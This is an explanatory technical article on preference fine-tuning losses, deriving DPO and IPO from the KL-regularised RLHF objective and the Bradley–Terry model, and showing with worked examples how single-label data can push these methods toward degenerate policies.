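# Preference losses that ignore the size of the reward difference: DPO, IPO, and reward-regression methods such as REBEL

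## How preference labels become a training signal

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two answers to a question is better. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and it now includes simpler methods that drop reinforcement learning and minimise a loss function on those judgements directly. The best known of these is direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO and the closely related identity preference optimisation (IPO) use only the order of the two answers, so they make no distinction between a slightly better answer and a much better one. Reward-regression methods, of which REBEL is the best known, train the model to reproduce a measured difference in quality. All of these methods rely on the same short piece of mathematics.

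A prompt, written x, is the text a language model responds to, and a completion, y, is the whole response. The model builds a completion one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the completion, π(y|x), is the product of its token probabilities. Researchers call the model in training a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the action is the entire completion, which receives one reward at the end (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

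*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual way of collecting comparisons. Developers fine-tune a model on good examples of the task, draw two completions from it for each prompt, and ask a person which is better. Each record in the resulting dataset holds the prompt, the winning completion and the losing completion, but not how much better the winner was.

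### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn such records into numbers, most methods assume that every completion has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that annotators pick the completion with the higher reward more often, though not always. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y beats y′ | x) = exp(r(x,y)) / [exp(r(x,y)) + exp(r(x,y′))] = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))

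Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. The probability depends only on the reward gap, the reward of one completion minus the reward of the other. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and each further increase adds less.

Suppose a prompt has three possible completions, A, B and C, with rewards 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, because the reward gap is 0.1, and A to C 95.3% of the time, because the gap is 3.0. If annotators label each of these two pairs once, A wins both comparisons with a probability of about one half. The dataset then records both wins in the same form, although one gap is thirty times the other.

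Near-ties like A and B are common in practice because both completions usually come from the same model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers warned that there is no clear right answer when two outputs are similar. When they compared four samples at once, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong assumption that reward gaps add up: if A leads B by 0.1 and B leads C by 2.9, A must lead C by 3.0. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards fits. The model also treats disagreement as a sign of a small gap. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the preference probability as an average over the people who might be asked. A 50% split may then mean that everyone is indifferent or that two halves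 of the population hold strong and opposite views, and Bradley–Terry assigns a gap of zero in both cases.

A reward model is a network that estimates r(x,y) from the labels. Developers typically take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and completion. They fit the model by maximum likelihood, minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the winning completion and y_l the losing one.

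### Expected reward minus a KL penalty

Given a reward, the standard aim of RLHF is to find the policy π that maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over completions drawn from π, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart, and the number β sets its price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

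Reinforcement learning optimises this objective by sampling. REINFORCE draws completions from the current policy and moves each one's log-probability in proportion to its reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does much the same but clips each update to limit how far the probabilities move in one step.

The objective also has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Under the best policy, a completion's probability is its reference probability times an exponential function of its reward, π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), divided by the partition function Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of that product over all completions, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

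*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a compact proof. Write the reward as β·log exp(r(x,y)/β), so that it fits inside the same logarithm as the KL term. For a single prompt, the objective becomes −β times the average, under π, of

log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)) ]

The denominator is π*(y|x) multiplied by Z(x). Taking Z(x) out of the logarithm leaves

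objective = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the unique maximum is at π = π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Research on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered this earlier work.

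If the reference policy gives completions A, B and C a probability of one third each, and β = 1, the optimal policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the rewards. These exponentials are 7.39, 6.69 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives the probability of that completion.

| Completion | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log of optimal over reference |
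|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| B | 1.9 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.33 | 0.03 | −2.57 |

The optimal policy gives C very little probability but keeps B nearly as likely as A. Its expected reward is 1.88 and its KL divergence is 0.31, for a net score of 1.57. A policy that always answered A would have an expected reward of 2.0 and a KL divergence of log 3, about 1.10, for a net score of 0.90, which is worse than the untrained reference policy's 0.97.

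Without the KL penalty, the size of the gaps would not affect the optimum. As β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on A, whether A leads B by 0.1 or by 10. Even at β = 0.1, the optimum is about 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B, with almost nothing for C. At β = 10, it is 0.37 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.27 for C. The argument for measuring gaps therefore applies only to training that keeps the penalty. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL term, partly because their reward functions are harder to exploit than a learned model of human taste.

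### How the partition function cancels

The formula for π* is hard to use directly on text, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible completion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 completions of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round the sum by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x)

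The unknown term β·log Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the completion. In the example it is 1.57, and subtracting it from the rewards 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0 gives the last column of the table. Two completions to the same prompt share this term, so subtracting one equation from the other cancels it.

What remains is a statement about the log-ratio gap, which Azar and colleagues write as h:

h(y,y′) = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)]

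It measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of y than that of y′, relative to the reference policy. Anyone with access to the two models can compute it from four log-probabilities. At the optimum,

β · h(y,y′) = r(x,y) − r(x,y′)

The log-ratios are 0.43 for A, 0.33 for B and −2.57 for C, so h is 0.43 − 0.33 = 0.1 for A and B, and 0.43 − (−2.57) = 3.0 for A and C. Both values match the reward gaps, as expected with β = 1.

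Conversely, suppose β·h equals the reward gap for every pair of completions to a prompt. Then log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] must equal r(x,y)/β plus a constant, and because probabilities must sum to one, the constant is fixed and the policy is π*. A developer can therefore train on pairs alone, without computing Z(x) or running a reinforcement learning loop, provided that the pairs cover the completions that matter. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same argument with the current policy in place of π_ref and a step size η in place of 1/β.

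The identity holds for any reward function, including an automatic metric, and its derivation does not use the Bradley–Terry model. That model is used when labels are the only evidence about the reward. It fits well with the identity because neither is affected by a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt. For example, raising the rewards of A, B and C by 5 each changes neither the annotators' choices nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in general. They also prove that, among all the reward functions that differ only by such constants, exactly one has the form β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] for some policy π. This is the policy's implicit reward, which the policy behaves as if it were maximising.

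The scale of the reward matters more than any constant added to it. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward and β by the same positive factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the effect of a reward gap of 3.0 on the optimum depends on its ratio to β. But the reward has a natural unit under Bradley–Terry, because a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance that the higher-reward response is preferred.

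Under the identity, choosing a preference loss means choosing what h should be for each pair. DPO pushes h using only which response won, while REBEL fits β·h to a measured reward gap by regression. The correct values are 0.1 for A against B and 3.0 for A against C, so any method that aims for the same value in both cases must miss at least one.

### Where gap information can come from

The sizes of the gaps must be supplied, most directly by repeated labels. If many annotators judge the same pair and a share p of them prefer y, inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives the gap as log[p/(1−p)]. Close pairs need many labels. With 100 labels on A against B, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.2, twice the gap, and it takes roughly 1,500 labels to tell the pair from a tie at the usual 95% level. Wide gaps are also hard to estimate, because the preference rate changes little as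 the gap grows. Doubling the gap from 3 to 6 moves the preference only from 95.3% to 99.8%. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% that looks like 100% because there are only a few labels. Three labels would all favor the better completion about half the time, and the formula would then return an infinite gap.

Developers rarely pay to have the same comparison labeled more than once. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists as a limitation that most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor because of cost.

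A reward model gets around the shortage by pooling labels across prompts. If completions like A beat completions like B only slightly more than half the time, but beat completions like C almost always, the fitted scores for A and B will be close together and those for A and C far apart, even though no pair has more than one label. The gap between two scores is then an estimate, and its quality depends on how well the model generalises to the completions being scored. The model contains no human judgement beyond the labels used to train it. So when a gap-aware method beats DPO using a reward model fitted to DPO's own dataset, its advantage must come from how it uses those labels, or from completions that the reward model scores and no person has compared.

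Ratings add information about the strength of a preference. An annotator, or a language model acting as a judge, can score each completion from 1 to 5, or mark on a graded scale how strongly they prefer one to the other. Many projects collect such grades but then reduce them to a winner and a loser, which Lambert describes as the most common practice. Lambert also cites early RLHF work that gathered preferences on an eight-point scale but trained its reward model on the binary outcome. One point on a five-point scale doesn't necessarily equal one unit of Bradley–Terry reward, so a developer who wants to use rating differences as reward gaps has to choose a conversion factor. Doubling that factor has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

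## DPO: what one label tells the loss

The loss for fitting a reward model is −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). Since the reward gap equals β·h at the optimal policy, Rafailov and colleagues put β·h in its place. The result is the DPO loss, which for one labelled pair is

loss = −log σ(β·h(y_w,y_l))

DPO trains only the policy, whose implicit reward replaces the reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(β·h) is the probability that an annotator with this implicit reward would choose the winning completion. Training starts from the reference policy, where h is zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. The loss falls to 0.05 when β·h reaches 3 and approaches zero as h grows.

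### The weight on each pair

The gradient of the loss, which determines each training step, is

−β·σ(−β·h) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the winning completion and lowers that of the losing one. The factor β·σ(−β·h) weights the pair. It is largest when the implicit reward ranks the two completions in the wrong order, and it shrinks as h grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that the method without this weight can cause the language model to degenerate.

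The weight depends on the policy's current gap, not on the true reward gap. At the start, every pair has weight β/2, whether the win was narrow or wide. Take completions A, B and C again, with rewards 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0 and β = 1. The pairs "A over B" and "A over C" both start with a weight of 0.5. When h for A over B reaches the correct value of 0.1, the weight is still 0.475, so the next step pushes A and B apart almost as hard as the first did. When h for A over C reaches the correct value of 3.0, the weight has fallen to 0.047, which still pushes A and C slightly further apart.

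### Many labels per pair

It would be wrong to conclude that DPO can never learn the size of a gap. Suppose that many annotators label the same pair, and a share p of them prefer A. Their labels push h up with weight β·σ(−β·h), and the other labels push it down with weight β·σ(β·h). The average push is

β · [p − σ(β·h)]

At the start, the push is 0.025β for A against B and 0.453β for A against C, about 18 times as much. It stops when σ(β·h) equals p, so β·h equals log[p/(1−p)], which is the true reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model. Information about the size of the gap comes from how often the labels disagree, which cannot be determined from one label.

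Azar and colleagues write DPO in two forms that distinguish these cases. The population loss averages over the preferences of everyone who might be asked, while the sampled loss averages over the labels in a dataset. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derive that perfect training on the true shares would make the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's equal to the reference policy's ratio multiplied by [p/(1−p)]^(1/β). For A against B, that multiplier is 1.1 at β = 1 and 2.7 at β = 0.1. DPO therefore finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited labels and the policy class contains that policy, as Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*.

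This result also depends on the Bradley–Terry model being correct, so that reward gaps add up. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li et al., 2026) measures how far preferences depart from the model by summing log[p/(1−p)] around a triangle of completions, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If the model is correct, the sum is zero. If annotators preferred A to C only 88% of the time, the sum would be about 1, and no policy could match all three preferences. The paper shows that a larger network cannot remove this error, because any policy's values of h must add up to zero around the triangle.

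Extra annotators help only if the dataset keeps their disagreements. Chen and colleagues note that the vast majority of preference datasets either use one annotator or release only aggregated labels. A majority vote among five annotators would turn the 52.5% preference for A over B into a 54.7% chance that A wins the vote, and the 95.3% preference for A over C into 99.9%. Even with unlimited pairs labelled this way, DPO's target reward gaps would be 0.19 and 6.9 instead of 0.1 and 3.0.

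### One label per pair

When a pair has one label, the observed share of annotators who prefer the winner is 100%, so log[p/(1−p)] is infinite. The DPO loss for that pair therefore has an infinite target and keeps falling as h grows. Chen and colleagues distinguish this case, where a single label gives a poor estimate of p, from a truly unanimous preference, for which an infinite ratio is correct. In an example from Azar and colleagues, the true preference is 80% but the sampled labels are unanimous, and the best policy under the sampled loss gives the losing completion zero probability.

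Raising β does not prevent this. At β = 10, a gap of 3.0 requires an h of only 0.3, but an infinite gap still requires an infinite h.

Suppose annotators label A over B, A over C and B over C once each. The reference policy gives each completion a probability of one third, β is 1, and the policy has a separate adjustable score for each completion. B wins one comparison and loses one, so under small gradient steps the two updates to its score cancel and it stays midway between the scores of A and C. The true reward gaps, however, are 0.1 between A and B and 2.9 between B and C. The table shows the policy as training continues. The net score is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, and its best possible value is 1.57.

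| h for A over B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Total DPO loss | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.08 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

The net score peaks near h = 1 and then falls, even though the DPO loss keeps decreasing. In the limit, the policy stops producing B, which is almost as good as A, and scores lower than it did before training. If the one label had favored B, which happens 47.5% of the time, the policy would have stopped producing A instead.

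Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as one way to reduce the damage, and in the example, stopping near h = 1 would work fairly well. A larger β does not change the limit, but it keeps a run that ends at a given loss closer to the reference policy. At β = 10, the total loss reaches 0.10 when h is only 0.3.

A reward model fitted to the same single labels has the same problem in principle, since the scores that best fit each pair are also infinitely far apart. Azar and colleagues argue that standard RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and lets the KL penalty hold the policy near the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. IPO restores a finite target by setting the same one for every pair, and soft labels do so by replacing the 100% preference probability with an estimate of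 p.

### Minimisers that abandon the winning completion

In the example, A ends up with all the probability because the labels cover every possible completion. A real dataset covers only a tiny fraction of them, and the DPO loss doesn't specify which completions should gain the probability taken from the losing ones.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider the case where each completion appears in only one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each completion. They prove (Proposition 1) that h is infinite for every pair at every global minimiser of the DPO loss, whatever the value of β. Under these conditions, training can reduce the loss on each pair independently, and that loss approaches zero only as β·h goes to infinity.

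Their Corollary 1 states that the policies that achieve this give zero probability to every losing completion and more than zero to every winning one. These are the only requirements, so the winning completions can have almost no probability in total, with the rest on completions that no annotator has seen.

Suppose the only label ranks A above C, and D is a meaningless string. The reference policy gives all three the same probability. At β = 1, a policy that answers A 99.9% of the time and C 0.1% of the time has a DPO loss of 0.001. Another policy answers D almost 99.9% of the time, A 0.1% of the time and C once in a trillion times. This second policy is useless to anyone who wants an answer, but its loss is only one billionth because it makes A a billion times as likely as C.

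The corollary shows that such minimisers exist, but training won't necessarily reach them. Fisch and colleagues also study gradient descent on one winning and one losing completion of equal length, using a simple model that ignores word order, so a completion's probability depends only on how often it uses each token. Each step raises the probability of the tokens that the winner uses more often than the loser. If the winner is "the answer is four" and the loser is "the answer is five", probability eventually moves to "four four four four". Fisch and colleagues prove that in cases like this an upper limit on the winner's probability falls at every step, and that probability moves away from the winner faster when the two completions are similar. They cite several earlier papers in which winning completions lost probability during DPO training of real language models.

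Their assumptions are simple, but they argue that real training has much in common with them, because most pairs have only one label or a few, and the policy can have billions of parameters, far more than there are labels. They write that β can slow the approach to a degenerate solution without changing where training ends up. They propose replacing the labels with the differences between a reward model's scores, which are finite.

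Real training runs seem to stop well short of these limits. A policy with an infinite h on every pair would rank every training pair correctly, but Chen and colleagues find that DPO rarely corrects a pair that the reference policy ranks wrongly, and that accuracy is low even on the training data. They also tested two public DPO models, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, on a validation dataset with several annotators per pair. Each model gave the preferred completion the higher probability in only 42% of pairs, or 53–54% after adjusting for length. Perfect training on the true preference shares would have given 97–99% at the median value of β. The infinite target therefore describes the direction in which training pushes h better than it describes the finished model. Stopping early still doesn't recover the sizes of the gaps, since A leads B by as much as B leads C in every row of the table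 above.

### What shared parameters recover

A language model uses the same parameters for all completions, so a training step on one pair also changes the probabilities of similar completions to similar prompts. This can partly substitute for repeated labels.

Suppose that 1,000 prompts each have a pair like A and B, labelled once, and that the policy has to use the same h for all of them. About 525 labels will favour the completion like A, and 475 the one like B. Raising h lowers the loss on the first group and increases it on the second, so the total loss has a finite minimum, at β·h = log(525/475) = 0.10, which matches the true gap. A thousand pairs like A and C would split about 953 to 47, which puts the minimum at β·h = 3.0, also the true gap.

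The substitution is only partial because a large model can also learn the details that distinguish each of the 475 exceptions. Once it can fit every label separately, the target for each pair is infinite again.

Wills and colleagues give conditions under which one label per pair is enough to estimate preference probabilities. Each of their n samples is a new prompt with two completions and one label. They bound how far the trained policy's average DPO loss on new pairs exceeds the lowest possible loss. The bound is the sum of four terms: the network's limited capacity, how far the true preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model, how easily the network can fit random labels, and a sampling error proportional to 1/√n. If all four are small, the policy's predicted preference probabilities are close to the true ones on average.

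The guarantee relies on assumptions that rule out an infinite target. Wills and colleagues require the true scores to vary smoothly across prompts and completions, which allows one label to inform another. They also clip the policy's scores to a fixed range and exclude preferences that are completely certain. Their scores come from a simple feed-forward network, and they do not show that a language model trained in the usual way meets these conditions.

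The bound is also weak for near-ties. If every pair were as close as A and B, a policy that ignored the difference entirely would have an excess loss of only 0.00125. With scores clipped between −2 and 2, more than 70 million labels are needed to bring the sampling term alone below that level at 95% confidence. Training may need far fewer because the bound covers the worst case, but the theory does not guarantee that a dataset of ordinary size will recover a gap of 0.1.

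Sharing can also link the probabilities of completions that should be able to change separately. Shi and colleagues construct an example with three actions. The first two have reward r, and the third has reward zero. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. They restrict the policy class so that the log-probability of the third action is always the average of the other two. The policy can therefore make the third action unlikely only by favoring one of the good actions and making the other unlikely too.

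When β is small compared with r, that is worth doing. At r = 3 and β = 0.1, a policy that almost always takes the first action has a net score of about 2.89, against 2.0 for the reference policy. RLHF learns the rewards first and then finds the better policy. DPO stays at the reference policy even with unlimited labels. Let u be the log-ratio gap between the first action and the second. The restriction makes the gap u/2 between the first and third actions and −u/2 between the second and third. Both good actions beat the third equally often, so the two comparisons pull u in opposite directions with equal force, and the reward r cancels out of the total:

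loss = −½·log σ(β·u) − ½·log σ(−β·u) − log σ(β·u/2) − log σ(−β·u/2)

This is smallest at u = 0 for all values of r and β. The third action keeps its probability of one third whether it is slightly or much worse than the others. Shi and colleagues also show that when the policy class is restricted, sampling new pairs from the policy during training does not always close the gap with RLHF.

Real language models are far more flexible than this policy class, so the example shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. Shi and colleagues argue that restrictions are still likely to affect a policy more than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score the finished completion, while a policy has to choose each token according to the rewards of all the completions that might follow and how likely the reference policy is to produce them. But DPO does better than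 RLHF if the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy.

DPO can also need more labels because the policy has the harder task. Shi and colleagues prove this for completions of two tokens, where the reward of the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward model can use the fact that most features are irrelevant, and with n labels its squared error in reward gaps shrinks roughly as k·log(d)/n. The policy's target for the first token also includes the value of what may come next, which can involve all d features, so DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, that is about 69/n against 1,000/n, ignoring constants. The faster rate requires a method that limits the number of features in use, which takes a lot of computation. They also analyse a method that needs less computation, but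 its guarantee is weaker and does not beat DPO's rate at the large sample sizes where the lower limit on DPO's error applies.

They also compared the two approaches on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using between 1,000 and 9,000 labels from a safety dataset. As the number of labels fell, a reward model built from GPT-2 outperformed the implicit reward that DPO learned from the same data. This was true for labels of which answer was better and for labels of which was safer.

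## IPO: regression to the same fixed gap for every pair

DPO's infinite target for a single label comes from converting an observed preference of 100% into log-odds, and Azar and colleagues designed IPO to avoid that conversion. They start from a more general objective, Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO), which for a single prompt is to find the policy π that maximises

average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

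The average is over completions y drawn from π and comparison completions y′ drawn from µ, the distribution that generated the dataset's completions. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of the preference probability. The objective uses preference probabilities instead of a reward.

The objective has the same form as expected reward minus a KL penalty, but the reward is replaced by the average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) over the responses y′ that y is compared with. If g(y) is that average, the earlier solution applies, and at the optimum β·h(y,y′) = g(y) − g(y′).

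Suppose first that Ψ converts a probability q into its log-odds, log[q/(1−q)]. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) is the reward of y minus the average reward of its opponents. That average is the same for every y and cancels. The best policy is therefore also the best one under the RLHF objective, and DPO reaches it with unlimited labels.

IPO instead uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which gives the method its name. Then g(y) is the average win rate of y, written w(y) below, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a random completion from µ. IPO maximises the policy's win rate against µ minus the KL penalty.

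### Deriving the loss

At IPO's optimum, h(y,y′) = [w(y) − w(y′)]/β. A policy could be trained to satisfy this equation by minimising

average of ( h(y,y′) − [w(y) − w(y′)]/β )²

over pairs drawn from µ. But a preference dataset contains labels, not win rates. Let I be 1 if the annotator prefers y and 0 if the annotator prefers y′. Azar and colleagues replace the loss with

average of ( h(y,y′) − I/β )²

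For any one pair this looks wrong, because the average of I is the probability that y beats y′, not the difference between two win rates. The two losses agree only after averaging over all pairs. Expanding the squares gives the same h² term in both, and the terms without h do not depend on the policy, so only the products with h need checking. Write u(y) for log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], so that h = u(y) − u(y′). If y is held fixed, I averages to w(y), and if y′ is held fixed, it averages to 1 − w(y′). Therefore

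average of h·I = average of u(y)·w(y) − average of u(y′)·[1 − w(y′)] = average of u(y)·[2w(y) − 1]

The other product, h·[w(y) − w(y′)], averages to twice the average of u·w, minus twice the average of u times the average of w. Each comparison has one winner, so w averages ½, and the two products have the same average. The proof requires y and y′ to be independent draws from the same distribution. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's answer breaks that condition.

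Each labelled pair can now enter the loss twice, once with the winner first and I = 1, and once with the loser first and I = 0. Swapping the order changes the sign of h but not its square, so the two entries average to

½·[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

The last term is a constant. Without it, the IPO loss for one labelled pair is

loss = (h(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2β))²

This is a least-squares regression in which every pair has the same target, 1/(2β). The label determines which completion should gain probability relative to the other, and β alone determines by how much. The gradient is proportional to the distance between h and the target and reverses when h passes the target, whereas a DPO step always increases h.

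### The fixed target in the example

With β = 1 and one label on each of the pairs A over B, A over C and B over C, the target for h is 0.5 on every pair. The three targets can't all be met, because h for A over C must equal the sum of the other two. The least-squares solution gives A, B and C scores of 1/3, 0 and −1/3, and probabilities of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. The rewards affect the policy only through the labels, so if B's reward were −0.9 instead of 1.9 and the labels were the same, the policy would be identical.

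Under IPO, B sits midway between A and C, as it did throughout DPO training on the same labels. IPO stops at the point on DPO's path where h for A over B is 1/(3β). At β = 1, the policy's net score is 1.24, compared with 0.97 for the reference policy and 0.90 at DPO's limit. With β = 1/3, IPO would stop at h = 1, where the net score is 1.44, and further training would not lower that score. No value of β can give the correct spacing, with A and B close together and C far behind.

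This changes with more labels. If a share p of annotators prefer the first completion of a pair, their labels give h a target of 1/(2β) and the other labels give it a target of −1/(2β), so the average target is (p − ½)/β. At β = 1, the average target is 0.025 for A against B and 0.453 for A against C. Fitting all the pairs together then gives the differences in average win rate. If µ is uniform and comparing a completion with itself counts as half a win, the win rates are 0.659 for A, 0.641 for B and 0.200 for C.

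| Pair | Reward gap | IPO target, one label | Fitted h, one label per pair | Fitted h, unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| B over C | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| A over C | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

With unlimited labels, the probabilities are about 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24. IPO's population loss therefore distinguishes narrow wins from wide ones, as DPO's does, but on a bounded scale. If C's reward fell from −1 to −10, the reward gap between A and C would grow from 3 to 12, but the difference in their win rates would grow only from 0.46 to 0.51.

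The probabilities are flat mostly because β has a different scale in IPO than in DPO. At β = 0.153, the values of h with unlimited labels become 0.12 for A over B and 3.0 for A over C, which gives almost the policy that RLHF aims for at β = 1.

Win rates also depend on the opponents. In the example, A's win rate is 2.5 percentage points higher than B's against A or B, but only 0.5 points higher against C, because both nearly always beat C. If almost all the sampled completions were like C, h for A over B would fall to about 0.005, although the reward gap would still be 0.1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference policy and µ. The average win rate is called the normalised Borda score in voting theory, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines that score in the same way.

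### The case for a bounded target

Azar and colleagues object that log-odds give too much weight to preferences that are already nearly certain. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds as much log-odds as raising it from 50% to 91%. A policy that maximises log-odds can therefore give up a large gain in probability on a contested comparison for a tiny gain on a settled one.

The same property lets a single label override the KL penalty in DPO for any β. But a difference in win rate cannot exceed 1, so h cannot exceed 1/β at IPO's population optimum. The policy can therefore change the odds between two completions by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 1.1 at β = 10.

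The simplest illustration in the IPO paper has two actions, a uniform reference policy and annotators who always prefer the first action. DPO's optimal policy always takes the first action, whatever the value of β. IPO's takes it with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. A developer who chooses a large β wants the policy to stay close to the reference, and in this example only IPO keeps it close. The drawback is that if annotators always prefer the good answer, IPO treats a pair with a good and a dangerous answer the same as a pair with a good and a dull one.

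They also argue that IPO does not require that a Bradley–Terry reward exist. Average win rates are well defined even if preferences are cyclic. These averages are still well defined if preferences have a consistent order but fit no set of rewards, which Wills and colleagues point out can happen. REBEL has a version for cyclic preferences.

IPO does not necessarily choose a better completion in such cases. Suppose again that annotators prefer A to C only 88% of the time, with the other preferences unchanged. A's average win rate falls to 0.635, below B's 0.641, so IPO gives B slightly more probability, even though most annotators prefer A to each alternative. DPO with unlimited labels also ranks B first if all pairs are compared equally often, because its best fit matches each completion's total expected wins. IPO's advantage is that its optimum has a clear meaning. It is the policy that maximizes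 the win rate against µ minus the KL penalty.

### What a finite target leaves open

Like DPO, IPO can move probability to completions that no annotator has seen. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises this objection to both methods. In the earlier example with the meaningless string D, a policy that answers D 99.9% of the time can still have an IPO loss of zero if β = 1 and A is e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely as C. Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique only when µ covers the same completions as the reference policy, and they use a three-action example to show that otherwise there are infinitely many minimisers.

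Chen and colleagues describe a different limit. If the reference policy makes the losing completion more than e^(1/(2β)) times as likely as the winning one, a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the loser a higher probability. At β = 0.1 that threshold is a factor of about 148, and the probabilities of long completions can easily differ by more. They suggest setting each pair's margin according to the reference policy's log-ratio. This would correct the ranking, but the size of the margin would depend on the reference policy's bias, not on how much better the winner was. A KL penalty is meant to preserve some of the reference policy's preferences, so a ranking that stays wrong isn't always a failure of the loss.

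### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses one action from a fixed list and there is no prompt. Their main experiment had three actions and the same labels as the example above, one for each pair. The first action beat both others, and the second beat the third. The policy had one adjustable score per action, and they trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, repeating each setting with 10 random seeds. DPO converged to always taking the first action at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as β increased.

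Another experiment includes an action that never wins, which Azar and colleagues argue is common in real data because a small dataset contains most completions only once. They report that DPO ignores the reference policy at every β, whereas IPO lowers the action's probability gradually as β decreases. But the dataset they print for this test compares only the first two actions, with each winning once. Neither loss would change the third action's score on that data, so the printed dataset probably contains an error.

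They also tested four actions whose preferences partly form a cycle. The fourth action beats each of the others 75% of the time, and the first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth more often than not. At β = 0.1, they report that IPO chose the fourth action and DPO the first, and attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference. But if all pairs are equally common, the optimum of the exact DPO loss should also favour the fourth action, which has 2.25 expected wins in three comparisons, while the first has 1.49. The reported difference may come from sampling or from how training was run.

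The largest test had 1,000 actions that annotators liked equally, a uniform reference policy and 1,000 random labels. The correct policy was uniform, but by chance some actions only won and others only lost. DPO pushed the probabilities of some losing actions down to about e^−57. IPO also did badly when β was small, but its policy came close to uniform as β grew. With 100 actions and between 100 and 1,000 labels, both methods approached the uniform policy as the number of labels increased, and IPO needed only a fraction of the labels that DPO did.

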